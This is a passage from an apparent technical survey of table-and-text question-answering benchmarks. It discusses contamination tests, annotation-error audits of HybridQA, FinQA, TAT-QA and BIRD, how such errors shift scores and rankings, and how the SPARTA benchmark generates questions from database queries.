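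To apply the probe to HybridQA, someone would first have to mark the supporting facts, because the benchmark records only the answer. The Rio question has three: the passage saying that Rio hosted the 2016 Games, the table row for 2016, and Yan Naing Soe's biography. One split separates the row from the two passages. If the passages are enough on their own, as they may be, the probe would count the answer as disconnected. Another split separates the passage about Rio from the other two facts. A current model can supply the location of the 2016 Games without that passage, so the probe would probably count its answer as disconnected too, even if the model had connected the other two facts correctly. A test would need invented names and places to tell these two cases apart.

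Counting questions would need a different test. A careful system can detect that evidence is missing when a tester removes the India paragraph, but not when a tester removes one row from the flag-bearer table and asks how many of the flag bearers were women. The table still looks complete, so a system that counts perfectly may give the wrong number.

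## Answers remembered from training

A model trained on Yan Naing Soe's biography may have memorized his birth date, 31 January 1979. It can then answer the Rio question without using the evidence it receives. Researchers call this problem contamination, meaning that the test questions, their answers or the facts behind them were in the model's training data.

Contamination was less of a concern in 2020. HYBRIDER copied every answer from a cell or a passage, so memory could help it choose between candidates but couldn't supply an answer that was missing from the evidence. Current models write their answers freely and have trained on far more text. Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025) point out in *T²-RAGBench* that developers train heavily on Wikipedia, the source for HybridQA and OTT-QA. Both benchmarks have been public since 2020. FinQA and TAT-QA appeared in 2021, so the company reports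 behind them are older than any current model.

### What a model may have learned

A model's training data may include the benchmark itself. If the data includes the Rio question with its recorded answer, the model can repeat the date without identifying the flag bearer.

The model may instead have seen only the source facts, for example in the athlete's Wikipedia biography. It then has to work out which athlete the question refers to, so it may do some of the intended reasoning, but with remembered facts rather than those in the table.

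A system can also learn a benchmark's patterns without having seen any test answer or source fact. For example, it can learn from HybridQA's training questions that answers are usually short names, dates or numbers copied from the evidence. This can raise its score without improving its reasoning, but it isn't contamination, because those questions are meant for training.

These habits should stop helping on a different benchmark. The trained reader beat HProPro with GPT-5 on OTT-QA, but when Park and colleagues ran both systems on SPARTA, the reader scored 11 F1 points lower than HProPro. Learned habits could explain the reversal, but so could SPARTA's counting questions and large tables, which suit a system like HProPro that writes and runs programs.

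### Asking without the table or text

In a closed-book test, the model gets the question and no evidence. The table below collects results from Agarwal and colleagues, Strich and colleagues, *TableRAG* (2025), and *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* (Bhandari, Xing and colleagues, 2024). WikiTableQuestions is a benchmark on Wikipedia tables without accompanying text, and TAT-DQA is closely related to TAT-QA. The scoring methods differ, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

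| Questions | Model | No evidence | With evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridQA | GPT-4 | 4.6 | 55.4 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| OTT-QA | GPT-4 | 4.9 | 58.9 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| HybridQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 | 47.9 | *TableRAG* |
| FinQA, reworded | Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 76.2 | Strich and colleagues |
| TAT-DQA, reworded | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.7 | 69.2 | Strich and colleagues |
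| TAT-QA | Average of large open models | 1 | 33 | Bhandari and colleagues |
| WikiTableQuestions | Average of large open models | 6 | 36 | Bhandari and colleagues |

A low closed-book score can mean that the question is incomplete without its table. Even a model that knows the birthday of every flag bearer in Rio can't tell which country's flag bearer the Rio question is about. OTT-QA's questions are supposed to stand alone, yet GPT-4 scored barely better on them. It seems to have remembered few of the answers, although exact matching would also have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.

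DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, has the highest closed-book score on HybridQA. In the *TableRAG* experiments, where a language model judged the answers, it got 24.4% right with no evidence. That is about half the score of the best system with evidence (48.5%), and higher than the scores of two of the three models that answered from the results of a simple search. DeepSeek-R1 may have retained more facts from training than the other models, or its long reasoning may help it connect those facts, which would be multi-hop reasoning but not over the table and text.

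Strich and colleagues first had a language model add details such as the company and year to each question in the financial datasets. Experts judged that only 11.8% of a sample of the original questions had a single correct answer without the document, compared with 93% of the reworded ones. The TAT-QA score of 1% in the table is therefore weak evidence of how much models remember, because few models could identify the company from the original wording.

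The reworded questions are a better test, and the scores on them are still low. These scores may be slightly too high, because the scoring ignores minus signs and powers of ten and accepts any number within 1% of the recorded answer. A guess with random digits would pass nearly 1% of the time. Many FinQA answers are also calculated from several figures, so a model that remembers a report may never have seen the answer.

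Lucky guesses matter much more in multiple-choice tests. *TeleTables* (2026) asked openly available models about tables in telecommunications standards without showing them the tables. The models averaged about 35%, and the best reached 40.6%. If each question had four options, guessing alone would give 25%, so most of the average score would not require remembering the tables.

A closed-book test can also miss answers that a model remembers only after seeing part of the evidence. Suppose a model fails the Rio question when it sees neither the table nor the biography. Given the table, it finds Yan Naing Soe's name in the 2016 row and remembers his birthday without reading his biography. A tester might conclude from the closed-book result that the model needs both the table and the biography, when it needs only the table. To discover this, the tester would have to remove only the biography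 and keep the table.

Closed-book tests don't show whether a model has seen the benchmark or only the facts behind it. Researchers try to find out with tests of verbatim memory, in which they give the model part of a dataset and ask it to continue. Bordt and Nori (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, used such tests to show that language models had trained on many popular tabular datasets. For a question-answering benchmark, a tester could give the model the first half of a question and see whether it supplies the rest.

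A model that fails to reproduce a table may still have learned from it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) applied Bordt's tests to well-known datasets. On a dataset about irises, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows correctly, while Llama-8B completed 5. On two equally famous datasets, one about incomes and the other about *Titanic* passengers, every model scored close to zero, although a finer test found signs of contamination. Whole tables are also hard to recall. *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) gave GPT-4 a description and column names and asked for the table, and GPT-4's best F1 score was 19.6%.

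### Changing a cell

A more direct test changes the evidence so that the right answer changes too. Bhandari and colleagues use a table of one athlete's competitions, which lists the 1998 Asian Games in Bangkok and the 2002 Asian Games in Busan. The question is "What was the first venue for the Asian games?" They replace Bangkok with Beijing, which makes Beijing the right answer.

- If the model answers Beijing, it has used the altered table.
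- If it answers Bangkok, it has almost certainly relied on memory, because Bangkok no longer appears in the table.
- If it answers New Delhi, it has probably remembered where the first Asian Games of all took place, in 1951.
- If it answers Busan, it has probably read the wrong row.

A table-text question needs more than one such change. If a tester changes the birth date in Yan Naing Soe's biography to 12 May 1984 and the model gives the new date, the model has read the biography but may have ignored the table. To test whether it used the table, the tester can swap the names in the 2012 and 2016 rows, so that the right answer becomes Zaw Win Thet's birthday. The tester must also make both biographies agree with the new table. If Yan Naing Soe's still mentions the 2016 Games, it contradicts the table, and neither answer is clearly wrong.

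Bhandari and colleagues changed cells in 141 WikiTableQuestions examples. The large models they tested, released in 2023 and 2024, averaged 36% on the original questions and 21% after the change. When the team instead deleted the answer from the table, the models still gave it 7% of the time, about as often as with no table. If the models could recall only about 7% of the answers, memory probably explains no more than half of the 15-point drop. ChatGPT wrote the replacements, and some may have been confusing. Replacing the answer with a meaningless string lowered the score further, to 14%.

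Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested newer models with more careful changes. They made two versions of a football database, one with real facts and one with altered capitals, stadiums, birth dates and other details that models are likely to know. They kept the links between tables the same and changed connected details, such as a country's name and its code, together. A program computed the answers to 214 questions on each version. The models weren't told which version they had.

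| Kind of question | Number | GPT-5.4-Mini, real → altered | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, real → altered | Qwen3.5-9B, real → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in one table | 61 | 100% → 100% | 98% → 100% | 98% → 97% |
| Follow a link between tables | 79 | 95% → 85% | 95% → 89% | 90% → 70% |
| Order, count or compare linked records | 74 | 77% → 58% | 95% → 89% | 66% → 55% |

All three models copied an altered value from a single table almost perfectly but had more trouble carrying it through several steps. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini's correct answers fell from 57 to 43. Gemini's fell from 70 to 66, a drop that could be due to chance.

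Wang and Liu attribute these drops to models relying on facts from their training instead of the table. Many of the explanations they read for answers that had changed cited real-world facts. But they haven't yet counted how many wrong answers match the original database, or run a closed-book test. The scoring may also make the drops larger, because it marks a correct answer wrong if the explanation contradicts the table. Writing out their steps first might have helped the models keep track of the altered values, but they had to answer without doing so.

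Neither experiment changed cells in a table-text benchmark. Even a perfect score on altered tables would show only that a model can follow the evidence when it conflicts with memory. On the original questions, the evidence and the model's memory agree, so the model could use either.

### Shuffling and renaming

Changing the order of rows or columns tests whether a model depends on a familiar layout. *TrustDABench* (2026) requires that each row stay intact, that at least 80% of the rows move, and that the question not depend on the original order. Without the last requirement, the answer to a question about "the next" competition could change, and a model that read the shuffled table correctly would be marked wrong.

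In Bhandari and colleagues' tests, moving rows lowered the large models' average from 36% to 30% on WikiTableQuestions and from 33% to 30% on TAT-QA. Moving columns lowered the averages by only 1 or 2 points. But *MMTU* (2025), a much broader set of table tasks, found that moving columns hurt performance more than moving rows did.

A single shuffle of a table's rows and columns can easily miss a model's weakness. *The Power of Order* (2026) calculates that a table with eight rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion possible arrangements (8! × 8!), so it searches for the one most likely to make a model fail.

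Shuffling a table's rows is a poor test for remembered facts, because the right answer stays the same. A model that has memorized Yan Naing Soe's birthday will give it wherever his row appears. Changing the prompt's wording has the same limitation. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025) presents each example in 35 formats, so memorizing one exact version earns little credit, but a model that has memorized the underlying fact can still answer correctly in all 35.

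Replacing real names with invented ones removes most of the help a model gets from memory, provided the other details don't identify the person. When Tao and colleagues did this to MuSiQue questions, current models lost only about 2 points, so their high scores there didn't depend much on remembered names. Renaming columns is riskier, because changing "Date of birth" to "Column 4" removes information the model needs to understand the table.

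### Using data newer than the model

A tester can also ask about events that happened after a model's training data ends. The model can't have seen these questions or the new facts, but it may still know some of the answers. For example, Wikipedia may have had a new flag bearer's biography for years before the Games. For a clean test, the answer itself must be new, such as the athlete's result at those Games.

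A lower score on new questions doesn't prove that the model remembered the old ones, because the new ones may be harder. Testers can check this with an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If the older model scores equally well on both sets and the newer model scores higher on the old set, the newer model probably remembered the old questions. The new questions stop being useful for this test once later models train on them.

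None of the table experiments described here used data newer than the models. For text, NeoQA serves a similar purpose with invented news events, which don't become outdated as models train on more recent news, although the benchmark itself can still leak into the training data.

### SPARTA's public sources

SPARTA's questions are new, but much of its data was already public. Park and colleagues took the basketball data from ROTOWIRE, a collection of game reports, and from six datasets on the data-sharing sites Kaggle and data.world. The film and hospital data also come from Kaggle. A model could easily remember from training that Larry Bird won the MVP award in 1986.

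A model is much less likely to have memorized that 4,877 films in one database meet two rating conditions. Counting questions therefore offer some protection, as long as the answer depends on the exact contents of the database. Park and colleagues' main results and ablations don't include a closed-book test, so the share of SPARTA questions that models can answer from memory is unknown. Memorization would normally raise scores, so it can't explain why GPT-5 systems average only about 40 F1 on SPARTA. Memorization could become a problem if later models score much higher.

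### When using memory is legitimate

People who ask when a flag bearer was born usually just want the right date, whether the model finds it in a table or remembers it. *TARGET* (Ji, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding relevant tables, tells the model in its prompt to use its own knowledge if the tables don't help and it is confident of the answer. *TARGET* also tests the model with no tables, to measure how much memory contributes.

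Even a test of reasoning requires some background knowledge, such as knowing that a judoka is a judo athlete. A model that knows Rio hosted the 2016 Games skips only one intended step, but a model that remembers the athlete's birthday skips all of them. In that case, a correct answer is evidence that the model knows about Olympic athletes, but not that it can combine a table with text.

Memorization can also cause wrong answers. Wang and Liu note that a table may contain private, recently updated or deliberately hypothetical values. An analyst who changes last year's sales to see how profits would respond needs a model that uses the changed figure, even if it has memorized the real one.

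## Annotation errors and their effect on scores

Tests for shortcuts and memorization compare a system's answers with the recorded ones, so they depend on the recorded answers being right (premise 1). Park and colleagues rechecked random samples of 100 questions from several benchmarks and sorted the faults into three categories.

- **Redundant modality:** the question is labelled cross-modal although the table or the text alone is enough, because both contain the same fact. The Rio question belongs here if Yan Naing Soe's biography mentions that he carried the flag in 2016. The recorded answer, his date of birth, is still right.
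- **Incomplete answer set:** several answers are correct but the benchmark records only one. Suppose a question asks which flag bearer was a judoka, two of them were, and the answer key names one.
- **Incorrect or unanswerable:** the recorded answer is wrong, or nobody could derive it from the evidence. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) gives an example of a wrong answer from a different kind of benchmark. The question asks when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, and the recorded answer is 1984, the year of his debut, instead of 1995. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, give an unanswerable example from FinQA, which asks for the debt due in 2006 although the table starts with 2007.

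Park and colleagues report each category as a percentage of the faulty questions. The table converts these percentages into numbers of questions per 100.

| Benchmark | Redundant modality | Incomplete answer set | Incorrect or unanswerable | Any fault | Fault in the recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridQA | 11 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 10 |
| MultiHiertt | 4 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 22 |
| TAT-QA | 29 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
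| FinQA | 7 | 0 | 10 | 17 | 10 |

The last column excludes redundant modality because it is a fault in the question's design, not its answer. This lowers the count most for TAT-QA, which has the most faults overall but only one bad answer in 100. MultiHiertt has the least reliable answers, with more than a fifth of them wrong, incomplete or impossible to derive.

### How recorded answers go wrong

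Tables lead to particular kinds of annotation error. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) lists 106 corrections to a set of questions about long documents. For one question, the annotator counted 17 entries in a troubleshooting table that has 15, because some cells ran over two lines. For others, annotators copied a value from the row next to the correct one, and these errors are the hardest to spot because the value looks plausible. Another question was about a financial ratio of the packaging company Amcor, but the document was Best Buy's annual report and the recorded answer was Best Buy's own figure.

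Reference answers are often incomplete when they are lists or descriptions. For *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), reviewers examined cases where the model and the human annotator disagreed on questions about company reports, and found that the annotator was wrong in many of them. They revised 67 reference answers that were incomplete and 15 that the report didn't support. This kind of review can miss mistakes that the annotator and the model share, because they produce no disagreement.

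### Checking the audit

Park and colleagues give two error rates for FinQA, 27% in their main table and 17% in the appendix. The main table still has 27% in the version they published at a 2026 conference. The 27% is probably a typing error, because the breakdown by category, 41.2% and 58.8%, matches 7 and 10 out of 17, and no whole numbers that add up to 27 give those percentages.

The main table also gives OTT-QA an error rate of 21%, the same as HybridQA's, but the appendix has no row for OTT-QA. The two benchmarks share most of their questions, so the figure may come from the HybridQA audit. OTT-QA's true rate could be higher or lower. Workers rewrote the questions for OTT-QA to make their answers unique, which may have fixed some incomplete answer sets, but a search through all of Wikipedia can turn up correct answers that a single table doesn't contain.

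Error rates estimated from samples of 100 have wide margins of error. HybridQA's 21 faulty questions give a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 30%. Its 10 faulty answers give an interval of about 5% to 17%, and MultiHiertt's 22 faulty answers give one of about 15% to 31%. The audit can show that MultiHiertt has a much higher rate of faulty answers than TAT-QA, but not whether HybridQA has a lower rate than FinQA.

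The number of redundant questions in TAT-QA, 29, is also puzzling. Annotators labelled only about 32% of TAT-QA's questions as drawing on both the table and the text, so a random sample of 100 should contain about 32 such questions. Either nine in ten of these really need only one source, or the auditors counted some questions that the annotators never labelled as needing both.

Park and colleagues had a stake in the result, because they were proposing SPARTA as a replacement for these benchmarks and reported a 0% error rate for it. The appendix on the audit is a single table, with no information on how many people checked each question or how often they agreed. Independent checks are therefore valuable, and a few exist.

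Agarwal and colleagues reviewed their system's answers to 100 HybridQA questions. The scoring program had marked 41 of them wrong, but the team judged that 17 of those were correct but worded differently and that 7 reflected faults in the dataset. The count of 7 is close to Park and colleagues' 10, although the team would have found only faults that cost its system points. In *BlendSQL*, Glenn, Dakle and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 HybridQA answers that had been marked wrong and attributed only 17 of the errors to their system. Their other categories include wrong recorded answers and questions with several correct answers. Developers also have an interest in finding faults in the benchmark, since each one makes their system look better.

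Tang and colleagues did the best check of FinQA and TAT-QA, on larger samples. They used the versions in BizBench, a collection that pairs each question with a short Python program that computes the answer. Eight graduate students trained in finance and computer science did the first reviews, two per question, and two certified financial analysts settled disagreements. The reviewers corrected the answers to 55 of 795 FinQA questions (6.9%) and clarified another 58 questions (7.3%). For TAT-QA, they corrected 19 of 288 answers (6.6%) and clarified 9 questions (3.1%).

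The FinQA result is fairly close to Park and colleagues' 10%. The TAT-QA result is higher than their 1%, which has a 95% interval that ends at about 5%. The sample may explain part of the difference, because the BizBench version contains only questions that need a calculation. Turning those questions into programs may also have introduced errors. One TAT-QA question in the collection asks for "the change in total cost of revenue" between 2018 and 2019. The costs were 51,896 and 48,881, so most readers would answer −3,015, but the recorded answer is −5.81, the percentage change.

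*TableQAKit* (2023), a software toolkit, also mentions "many annotation errors" in TAT-QA but gives no count. Its developers needed a mathematical expression for each answer, so some of these errors may be in the recorded calculations rather than the final answers. Zhu and colleagues took more care over their answers than most benchmark creators. They hired only candidates who scored at least 95% on an entry test, then had two other people check each annotation in turn. The rate of wrong answers is therefore plausibly low, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that it exceeds 1% for calculations.

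### Wrong labels and strict scoring

Strict scoring also lowers systems' scores, as with "Johnson City, Tenessee". *Exploring Hybrid Question Answering via Program-based Prompting* (2024), which introduced HProPro, reports a review of 200 of that system's errors on HybridQA. In a quarter of them, the system's answer meant the same as the recorded one but was written differently.

HybridQA's official scoring program treats "seven" and "7" as different answers, so it can mark a correct answer wrong. Glenn and colleagues counted 101 recorded answers in the development set that contain a number in words, such as "three campuses", and 697 that contain one in digits. To avoid such errors, they used a more lenient scoring program.

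Developers can fix strict scoring by changing the scoring program, but a person has to reread the evidence to fix wrong labels. The two problems affect a system's score in similar ways, and strict scoring was the larger one in Agarwal and colleagues' sample. Their system officially got 59 of 100 questions right. Another 17 answers were correct but worded differently, which raises the total to 76. Of the remaining 24 questions, 7 were faulty and 17 were real mistakes by the system.

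### Which way each fault moves a score

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong recorded answer, a the system's accuracy on the other questions, and m how often it gives the recorded answer when that answer is wrong. The system's score S is then:

S = (1 − e) × a + e × m

A system that reasons perfectly has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If incomplete answers count as wrong, this ceiling is about 90 EM for HybridQA and FinQA, 78 for MultiHiertt and 99 for TAT-QA. Because the samples were small, HybridQA's ceiling could be from about 83 to 95. The crowd workers in Chen and colleagues' human baseline scored 88.2 EM, so they may have made very few real mistakes.

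When a benchmark records only some of the correct answers, exact match (EM) can give a higher score to a system that stops at one answer than to a system that finds them all. Suppose two flag bearers were judokas but the benchmark records only one. A system that names both scores 0 on EM and 0.67 on F1. A system that stops at the first judoka it finds has an even chance of naming the recorded one, so it averages 0.5 on both measures.

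Redundant modality gives points to systems that use only one source, up to 11 in 100 on HybridQA by Park and colleagues' count, without lowering the score of a system that reasons well. The real number is probably higher, since a passage-only system from 2020 scored 19.1 EM. HybridQA scores would then overstate cross-modal skill even if every recorded answer were right.

These effects partly cancel out. Suppose a system scores 60 on HybridQA and never matches a wrong or incomplete answer. It then got 60 of the 90 questions with sound answers right, or 67%. If those 60 include all 11 redundant questions, it got 49 of the remaining 79 right, or 62%. Its accuracy on sound cross-modal questions is therefore between 62% and 67%, so if the audit is roughly right, annotation errors alone don't make HybridQA scores around 60 very misleading.

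Annotation errors matter more when systems score near the maximum or when one system has learned the annotators' habits. The next example uses invented success rates but takes its error rate from MultiHiertt, where 22% of the recorded answers are wrong.

| | Accuracy on sound questions | Matches with wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, not trained on the benchmark | 90% | 0% | 70.2 |
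| System B, trained on the benchmark | 80% | 50% | 73.4 |

System A is more accurate, but B ranks higher because it repeats half of the annotators' mistakes. In general, if e is the share of questions with wrong reference answers, the worse system ranks higher when its advantage in matching those answers, multiplied by e, is larger than its disadvantage on sound questions, multiplied by 1 − e. In HybridQA, e is 10%, so matching wrong answers can add at most 10 points. That is slightly more than the trained S3HQA system's 8-point lead over HProPro with GPT-5, but S3HQA would have to match nearly every wrong answer to gain its lead this way. The lead more likely comes from S3HQA's training on HybridQA's phrasing.

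A system that scores 97 on HybridQA would have to match about seven of the ten faulty answers in every 100. It could match two or three of these by luck where the listed answer is incomplete, but matching the others would suggest that it had learned the annotators' habits or had seen the test data in training. The questions would need rechecking before anyone drew that conclusion, because the rate of faulty answers is an estimate from 100 questions.

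### Re-scoring text-to-SQL systems

Nobody seems to have corrected part of HybridQA or OTT-QA and then compared many systems on the original and corrected versions. Researchers have done this for text-to-SQL, a related task in which a system turns a question into a database query. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited two widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*.

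Four researchers first used a program built on OpenAI's o3 model to look for annotation errors. For each question, the program ran test queries on the database, examined the results and reported any problems. Two of the researchers then independently checked every flagged question, and all four discussed the cases where those two disagreed. Finally, they looked for the same kinds of mistake in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added the errors from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

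One study found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider questions with public answers (62.8%). A question can have more than one kind of error.

| Kind of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | The question excludes the two end values of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
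| The annotator misunderstood the data | An event has several budget entries, but the query doesn't add them up | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator misunderstood the subject | The query counts kindergarten pupils in "grades 1 through 12" | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to either of two columns | 78 | 18 |

Both benchmarks had already gone through review. BIRD's creators used double-blind annotation followed by an expert check, and Spider's creators corrected 45% of their examples in one round of validation and 5% in another. The true error rates could be higher than Jin and colleagues report, because they didn't recheck every question that their program had passed. The program had missed 23 of the 161 errors that Arcwise found in BIRD. The researchers also rejected 17% of its reports on BIRD and 11% of those on Spider as false alarms.

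These rates aren't comparable with the 10% of faulty answers in HybridQA, because Jin and colleagues define errors more broadly. They count ambiguous questions, as well as faulty queries that happen to return the right result on the current data. Some of their objections are also debatable. BIRD gives systems a note with each question, and in the kindergarten example the note defines grades 1 through 12 as "K-12", so a system that follows it matches the annotator's interpretation. The Spider figure is for the August 2025 version, and the benchmark's team updated its recorded queries that October.

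To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's full development set and corrected the 48 that had errors. They changed the query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the accompanying note in 17. In six cases, they added rows to the database so that a wrong query could no longer produce the right answer by chance. They then ran the original and corrected versions through all 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard whose results they could reproduce.

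Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed from fourteenth to fifth. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh. GSR's score rose by 3%, but it dropped nine places because other systems improved much more.

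In 12 cases, CHESS went from wrong to right after the researchers corrected only the recorded query, and in 11 of them its own query matched the correction. In five of the 12, CHESS had counted correctly but was marked wrong because the recorded query counted the same thing twice. The annotators had left out the SQL keyword DISTINCT, which a query needs, for example, to count each patient once when finding how many patients had a test.

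SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned to write SQL, fell from 56% to 52%. Three of its answers changed from right to wrong when only the recorded query was corrected, and in two of them the model had left out DISTINCT, as the annotators had. It may have learned this from training examples or made the same natural mistake independently, but two cases are too few to tell which.

The rankings of the 16 systems on the original 100 questions and on the full development set agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order. The correlation between their rankings on the original and corrected questions was only 0.32. This second figure is very imprecise because there are so few systems, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. The corrections clearly changed the ranking, but the size of the change is uncertain.

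The corrected ranking may also be wrong. A score of 81% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a different sample could change the order again. Jin and colleagues also revised each question until their program agreed with it, for up to three rounds. This may have favored interpretations that language models tend to produce, and therefore systems built on those models.

The BIRD result is evidence that annotation errors can affect some systems more than others and so change their ranking. The effect would probably be smaller in a table-text benchmark with 10% faulty answers than in BIRD, where the researchers corrected 48% of the sample.

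### Scores on corrected financial questions

Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on both the original and the corrected questions. FinanceMath, the third dataset in the table, contains finance problems that require more specialized knowledge, and some of them include tables.

| Dataset | Questions changed | V3, original → corrected | R1, original → corrected |
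|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (BizBench version) | 14.2% | 61.8 → 85.4 | 60.9 → 87.4 |
| TAT-QA (BizBench version) | 9.7% | 89.2 → 91.7 | 89.6 → 93.8 |
| FinanceMath | 30.0% | 58.5 → 59.5 | 71.0 → 83.5 |

All the scores rose, as one would expect if good models had been losing points to bad labels. But at least 12 of the 26.5 points R1 gained on FinQA must have come from something other than the corrections. Even if R1 had failed every changed question before and answered them all correctly afterward, it would have gained only 14.2 points.

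Clearer instructions probably raised the scores. Tang and colleagues specified the units, the number of decimal places and whether to answer in percent. The instructions would now specify the form of an answer that a model had given as 0.096 and the benchmark had recorded as 9.562. The team also tightened the scoring, accepting answers within 0.2% of the recorded value instead of 1%, which should have lowered scores. The table therefore shows the combined effect of better labels, clearer questions and stricter scoring, and the separate effects are unknown.

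R1 scored 0.9 points below V3 on the original FinQA questions and 2.0 points above it on the corrected ones. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. FinanceMath provides better evidence that faults can hide a real difference between models. R1's lead there grew from 12.5 points to 24 after correction, so the original scores understated how much its longer reasoning helped.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports a similar rise in scores on two datasets that ask a model to translate English sentences into formal logic. About 42% of the examples checked had errors, and language models scored 11 to 23 points higher against the corrected answers.

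Aiera, a company that analyzes financial documents, built a much smaller corrected version of FinQA. Its developers noticed that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes disagreed with the benchmark because the recorded calculation was wrong, and that annotators used "portion", "ratio" and "proportion" interchangeably. They then verified 91 questions by hand. Claude 3 Opus scored highest on these, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo. Aiera claims that 91 questions are enough for a margin of error of 2 points, but a score of 70% on that sample has a margin of about 9 points, so the order of the three models is uncertain.

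Corrections to benchmarks can also contain errors. Aiera's post explains the difference between a portion and a proportion with an example that gives 30 green balls out of 100 as 3%. Tang and colleagues corrected the FinQA question about debt due in 2006, whose recorded answer, 9.562, is the percentage of the company's debt that was due in 2011. They changed the question to ask for the percentage due in 2011, but they also wrongly changed the date of the accounts to the end of 2011. The table describes the company's debts at the end of 2006.

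Many repairs involve a choice about what the question should mean. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* kept the recorded answer and changed only the question in 38 of its 106 corrections, often because the document supported two readings of the question. Rewording the question makes the recorded answer correct, but it can make the question easier, since the system no longer has to work out which reading the writer intended. A score on a corrected benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well a system calculates and looks things up than of how well it handles the vague questions people often ask.

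## SPARTA, a benchmark generated from database queries

Correcting the answers in an old benchmark doesn't change its mix of questions. For SPARTA, Park and colleagues generated new questions by reversing the usual order. A language model first writes a database query, the database computes the answer, and a model then rewrites the query as an English question. This lets the designers choose how many steps a question has, and nobody has to work out the answer by hand.

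### From a game report to a question

One SPARTA question, slightly reworded, is "Which centers taller than the average point guard drafted after 1990 had more than 8 rebounds in a game?" Heights, positions and draft years are in a table of 4,596 players, while rebounds are in written game reports.

A database can't search prose, so Park and colleagues also store the facts from the reports as table rows. A report that gives Andre Drummond 20 points and 17 rebounds becomes a row with his name and those numbers. The queries can then treat text and tables alike, but the systems being tested receive the original reports.

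Llama 3.1 70B, the language model that writes the queries, starts with the innermost one. It adds one clause at a time and runs the unfinished query, so it finds out at once if a condition excludes everybody. Here the innermost query computes the average height of the point guards, 73.9 inches. The model builds a query for taller centers around it, and a query for rebounds around that:

```
SELECT player FROM game_stats
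WHERE rebounds > 8 AND player IN (
    SELECT player FROM players
    WHERE position = 'Center' AND height > (
        SELECT AVG(height) FROM players
        WHERE position = 'Point Guard' AND draft_year > 1990))
```

The database returns a list that begins with Alex Len, Al Horford and Andre Drummond.

Queries with several conditions often return nothing. In an example with made-up players, Park and colleagues search for those born in 1980 or later who earn more than 800,000. Their program removes conditions, starting with the last, until the query returns someone. Without the salary condition, it returns John, Sam and Tom. The program picks one of them and finds which condition excluded him. The three earn 700,000, 600,000 and 650,000, so the language model lowers the limit to 600,000 and the query returns them all.

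With this repair step, the model needed 4,722 calls to produce 600 nested queries, compared with 8,253 without it. If every attempt had worked, it would have needed 3,074.

The repair also affects the questions. It sets the limit at 600,000 to get an answer, not because anyone wanted to know who earns that much. Since every query must return a result, no SPARTA question tests whether a system can recognize that nothing matches.

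Another program based on a language model turns each finished query into a question. Three computer science graduate students who knew SQL then checked and corrected the wording. They spent 1,493 minutes on 3,300 questions, or 27 seconds each, while HybridQA's crowd workers took two minutes to write each question. In 27 seconds a person can compare a sentence with a short query but can't find the answer again from the reports, which the method makes unnecessary as long as the database is right. These times leave out the work of building SPARTA's databases and HybridQA's own review by graduate students.

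The released benchmark has 1,130 questions on each of three subjects: basketball, films and a hospital's records. Park and colleagues describe a slightly smaller version in their paper. It works out to 1,100 questions per subject, with 500 that have no nested query and 100 for each of six nested shapes. Only the basketball questions use reports that people wrote. For the other two subjects, the team used existing tables and turned some of them into text with handwritten templates.

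### The scores

The table shows F1 scores. HELIOS is the search system that finds the evidence in the retrieval setting.

| Setting | System | Basketball | Films | Medical | SPARTA average | Older benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | HProPro with GPT-5 | 33.1 | 47.1 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 70.5 (HybridQA) |
| Oracle | ODYSSEY with GPT-5 | 28.4 | 24.2 | 54.2 | 35.6 | 69.5 (HybridQA) |
| Retrieval | HELIOS and HProPro with GPT-5 | 19.0 | 21.6 | 27.3 | 22.6 | 56.0 (OTT-QA) |
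| Retrieval | HELIOS and a reader trained on OTT-QA | 6.9 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 11.6 | 65.2 (OTT-QA) |

All four systems lose at least 30 points. The two oracle systems have almost the same exact-match score on SPARTA, 29.5 for HProPro and 29.7 for ODYSSEY, so HProPro's lead in F1 comes from partly correct answers.

The retrieval scores are low partly because systems have so much to find. To answer the question about tall centers, a system needs a report for every center who ever had more than 8 rebounds. HELIOS was the best search system on OTT-QA, where a question usually needs one table and one or two passages.

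### What the 30-point drop shows

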